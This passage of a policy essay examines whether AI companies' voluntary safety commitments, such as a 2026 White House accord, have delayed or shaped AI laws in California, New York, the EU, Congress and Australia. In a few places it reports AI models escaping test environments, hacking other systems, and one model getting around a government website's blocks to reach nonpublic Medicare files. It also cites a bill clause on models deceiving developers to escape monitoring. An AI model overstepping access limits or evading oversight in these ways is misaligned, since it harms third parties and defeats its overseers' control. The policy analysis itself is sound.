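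The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could instead copy INPO's staffing, with a permanent core paid industry salaries and engineers on long-term loan from companies. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. AI researchers cost much more than INPO's staff, but AI companies' other expenses are also much higher.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear plants or aircraft. An inspector who returns to a reactor after two years finds the same machine, while an AI company may have replaced its best model several times by then. However, INPO's inspectors spent much of their time on how people ran the plant, which changes more slowly than software. An AI inspector could check whether a company isolates its agents, reads its own alarms and lets a worried employee stop a test. Those habits would have mattered at OpenAI in July 2026 whichever model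 it was running.

The lack of an agreed measure of safety is a more serious obstacle. Other industries can count pounds of toxic emissions, emergency shutdowns or crashes per flight, though all of these measures are imperfect. King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care wasn't working only because a law had forced every large factory to report its emissions, including factories outside the program. They remark that such a study "would be almost impossible" in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. Counting incidents would be a start, but a careful company may report more of them because it looks harder, so the count would need an outside check before anyone used it to rank companies.

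Sanctions may be the easiest condition to meet without Congress, because insurers can impose them. AI developers could form a mutual insurer like the utilities', in which each company helps pay for the others' accidents and so has a financial reason to inspect the other companies. But the nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to the plants themselves, while the worst AI accidents would harm outsiders and could cause losses too large for three companies to cover. Developers would also have to want the insurance, whereas a nuclear operator can hardly do without it.

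None of this replaces a regulator that can stop unsafe work, and the National Commission describes what can happen when officials rely on voluntary measures instead. After power companies fought off regulation of toxic coal ash, they adopted a voluntary plan for handling it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. That same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary program that had let big investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed". Both cases fit the theory that voluntary action can prevent a law, although opponents had already blocked the coal ash rules when the companies adopted their plan.

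Even a strong American regulator would have less control over AI than the NRC has over reactors or the FAA over aircraft. A reactor stays where its owner built it, and the FAA can keep a foreign plane it considers unsafe out of American airspace. An open model that people download from abroad is much harder to keep out.

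## Whether industry cooperation has delayed or shaped AI law

Critics of cooperation between AI companies predict that it will delay legislation, while supporters predict that legislators will make the companies' voluntary practices compulsory.

If the critics are right, we should expect bills to lose momentum after the companies make a joint promise, and legislators to give the promise as their reason for waiting. A lack of new laws wouldn't be enough to show this, because Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects. If the supporters are right, we should expect new laws to require what some companies already do and to apply to companies that never volunteered. Similar wording would be stronger evidence. Both predictions could come true if legislators copied a voluntary practice and settled for a weaker law than they would have written without it.

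### The White House accord

If any promise has delayed a law, it is probably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

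The accord is about a page long. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
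- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, a company's outside auditor reports to that company's board. Large banks control their risks in much the same way, but they also answer to a regulator. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The accord creates no new legal duties and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) also quotes him praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

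The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published a set of deadlines, which Stan lists. (Musk's company appears there as SpaceX.)

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safeguards it will build, and by when |
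| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping its commitments |

The dates are useful because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but that check reveals little about the quality of the auditor's work. Stan points out that no deadline applies to the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release several models before the auditor finished. Each company also writes its own minimum standards.

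The companies agreed on the dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the task force's vice chairs, but his presence doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. In September he had said that everyone should be suspicious of AI companies asking for such an exemption.

### Cause or symptom?

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, accurately describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration then spent months dismissing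 concerns about AI and national security, and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

Congress wasn't close to passing a law before the accord either, so the accord can't have caused those earlier delays. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

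Legislators also kept working after the accord was signed. About a week later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published six principles for AI legislation (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). By early December, members of Congress had drafted the three strongest AI bills so far. This is only weak evidence against the prediction of delay, because writing a bill is much easier than getting a vote on it. The evidence for delay would be stronger if a congressional leader had dropped a planned vote because of the accord, but nobody appears to have reported such a case.

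A promise can't reduce the chance of a law by more than that chance was to begin with. Suppose that without the accord Congress had a 4% chance of passing a serious AI law by the end of 2026. The accord could then have lowered that chance by at most 4 percentage points. Now suppose the chance for 2027 is 30%, because Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the accord lowers it by 10 points, to 20%. So the accord may have done little to hinder legislation so far but could hinder it more next year.

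The timing makes this easier, because the companies' minimum standards are due about four weeks after the new Congress meets. A legislator who would rather not vote can propose waiting to see how they work, and the first audits will then give another reason to wait. People already disagree about how much the accord settled. Amodei called it "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that the job was done.

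The administration has been willing to intervene, though. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The administration seems to object less to using power over AI developers than to general rules that would also limit its own discretion. If so, the accord suits it well, because the companies make promises while the government remains free to decide case by case whether to press them.

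### How the safety framework became a legal duty

Safety frameworks are the best example of industry practice shaping AI law rather than delaying it. Anthropic voluntarily published the first one in September 2023. Less than two and a half years later, writing one was legally required in California and part of the standard way to comply with European law.

The EU's AI Act, which came first, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, but says little about how. The details are in a code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies. A developer that signs the code agrees to write a safety and security framework, follow it, and give it to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign still have to satisfy the Act in some other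 way.

The code requires companies to publish less than the American laws do. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. That may be why the French company Mistral, which signed, had still not published a framework in June 2026.

California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The duty to comply matters most, because a company that breaks its own framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener called these the country's first transparency requirements for the safety plans of the most advanced models. The law also protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

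New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for the developers the law covers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the AI Office and follow it |
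| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The EU could fine a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue up to $900 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation.

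Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. A company that has agreed to hire an auditor under the White House accord could presumably use the same one.

### Did voluntary practice cause these laws?

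The similarity is too close to be a coincidence, and other researchers have noticed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government was opposing state efforts to regulate. Wiener had also defended his earlier bill, SB 1047, as a way to hold companies to their own promises.

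Companies also had some influence over which of their practices became law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the controversy over SB 1047, state bills in California, New York and Michigan shifted towards transparency and away from liability. The leading developers already published frameworks, so they had little reason to oppose a requirement to do so, but they were not already paying for the harm their models cause.

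SB 1047 also gives a rough measure of the delay. It would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. The first such audits under any state law are now due in 2028, in a different state. Voluntary commitments probably explain little of that two-year gap. Opponents cited them, but Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky.

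The federal FRONTIER Act shows how quickly legislators can copy one another. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a much larger bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft with the laws of California and New York and found that, among other differences, it didn't require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident and left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which came out of the draft seven weeks later, matches the state laws on both points. It also uses California's wording in requiring developers to "write, implement, comply with" a framework.

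OpenAI wanted something similar. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's June plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This is good evidence for codification, since the company was asking the law to require duties it had once taken on voluntarily. But a company might also ask for this if it already complied with those state laws and wanted to avoid stricter ones.

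### What the law can and can't add

A law that enforces a company's own framework is only as strict as that framework. The July text of FRONTIER, for example, would require a yearly audit of whether a company complies with its framework. A developer that tested for four dangers after promising to test for five would fail, while one that promised and tested for only three would pass.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, but any company's lawyers would now be more wary of firm promises. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Legislators can prevent this by setting a minimum. FRONTIER would partly do so by having a new Under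 Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for what frameworks must cover.

Industry standards can also gain legal weight without new legislation. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they build industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks, and FRONTIER has a similar clause. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI agreed on a test of whether models help people make biological weapons, every large developer, including those that never joined, would have to explain how it dealt with that test. Supporters of cooperation could fairly call this a success, but critics could reply that three companies would be writing part of the law for their competitors without any public body's approval.

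A lot depends on how officials use their powers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should put SB 53 into effect. It describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check these disclosures.

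The report singles out three decisions California has to make early: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how to sort through incident reports. The second is probably the most important, because if officials accept a framework in which a company promises to "assess catastrophic risks using appropriate methods", nobody can show that the company broke it. The report also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation in California, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that improves itself. It describes SB 53 as a first step and recommends going further.

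The list of contributors shows how small this field is. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, which recommends requiring more from the companies. But if officials are going to verify what companies tell them, California needs to keep some of these people.

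### Three federal bills

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills in Congress. All three would go well beyond published frameworks by giving a new regulator power over releases, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
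| Party support | Both parties | Democrats | Democrats, though a Republican co-led the July version |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Release of a model | The Commerce Secretary can block it | The developer needs approval first | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Federal safety standards | Binding | Enforced through licensing | None that bind |

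One difference between the SAFE AI Act and MONITOR is that SAFE lets a developer sell a model unless an official stops it, while MONITOR makes the developer wait for approval. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore let models through under SAFE but hold back safe models along with dangerous ones under MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which fits the administration's treatment of Anthropic's models in June.

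FRONTIER's verifiers would resemble the licensed private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. In the July text, a verifier has to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses its license if models it has verified are inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives a verifier a good reason to report problems. The definition of adequate protection is looser. A developer has to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which is close to the argument Anthropic now makes in its risk reports. A company that believes its model will cure diseases could use this definition to justify a great deal of risk.

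SAFE is the most ambitious of the three. It would let the federal testing center, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would restore some of the liability that state bills dropped after SB 1047. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill also includes civil penalties and sets a minimum that states could exceed.

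The bill's main weakness is timing. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, those measures would start in autumn 2028. Until then, voluntary testing would have to substitute for them, which may be the best practical argument for continuing it whatever Congress does.

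The bills also reflect what companies did first. On 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer. The next day, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could make all companies accept them. He introduced MONITOR less than three months later. Schiff, at least, treated a voluntary offer as a reason to legislate sooner. He wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and that this had failed.

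### Do incidents matter more?

Legislators may be responding mostly to accidents, in which case industry cooperation has little effect on them. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cite accidents as a reason to legislate. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer said that recent incidents showed the task was urgent. Trahan's camp similarly argued for FRONTIER by saying that Congress must act "before the next major incident" (Capitol Releases).

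The dates support only part of this explanation. The EU's code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the draft that became FRONTIER all came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack can't explain why legislators wanted safety frameworks, though it could explain why they now want more. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws so broadly that Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written, though he also called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed. The sponsors narrowed that provision in July, and by December none of the three bills would override a stronger state law.

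Other events could have caused the same change. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities, and Bullock dates the shift in the debate from then. Nothing had gone wrong by then, so the disclosure may have influenced officials as much as an accident would. Democrats then won the midterm elections in November, which gave legislators more reason to write stricter bills. All of this happened within eight months, so nobody can say how much each event contributed.

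Incidents can also lead to legal action without a new statute, as in California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate. It would probably look to OpenAI's own framework and its competitors' practices. Voluntary standards could therefore help decide the case, and a company that takes less care than its rivals would be easier to sue.

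Australia is the clearest case of an incident leading to proposed legislation. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a government website and reached nonpublic files in a Medicare statistics portal. The harm was small. The government said the model had obtained no personal details and that the data has since become public. But on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and announced six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

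Developers would have to:

- keep security controls over development and deployment;
- manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- comply with standards that the government updates as the technology changes.

The incident explains why Australia acted in November, but not most of the duties on this list. For example, a framework for biological weapons would not have kept a model out of a statistics portal. Four of the six duties resemble promises that companies had made in Seoul, and California already required developers to report serious incidents, so Australian officials had plenty to copy when they needed rules. The sixth duty departs furthest from voluntary practice, because companies could no longer decide for themselves when to raise or lower their standards.

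The proposal is still far from becoming law. The government has promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties, but it has not said how large they would be or when it will introduce a bill, and it plans more consultation first. AI companies will have time to argue that their own standards make the law unnecessary, or to help write it.
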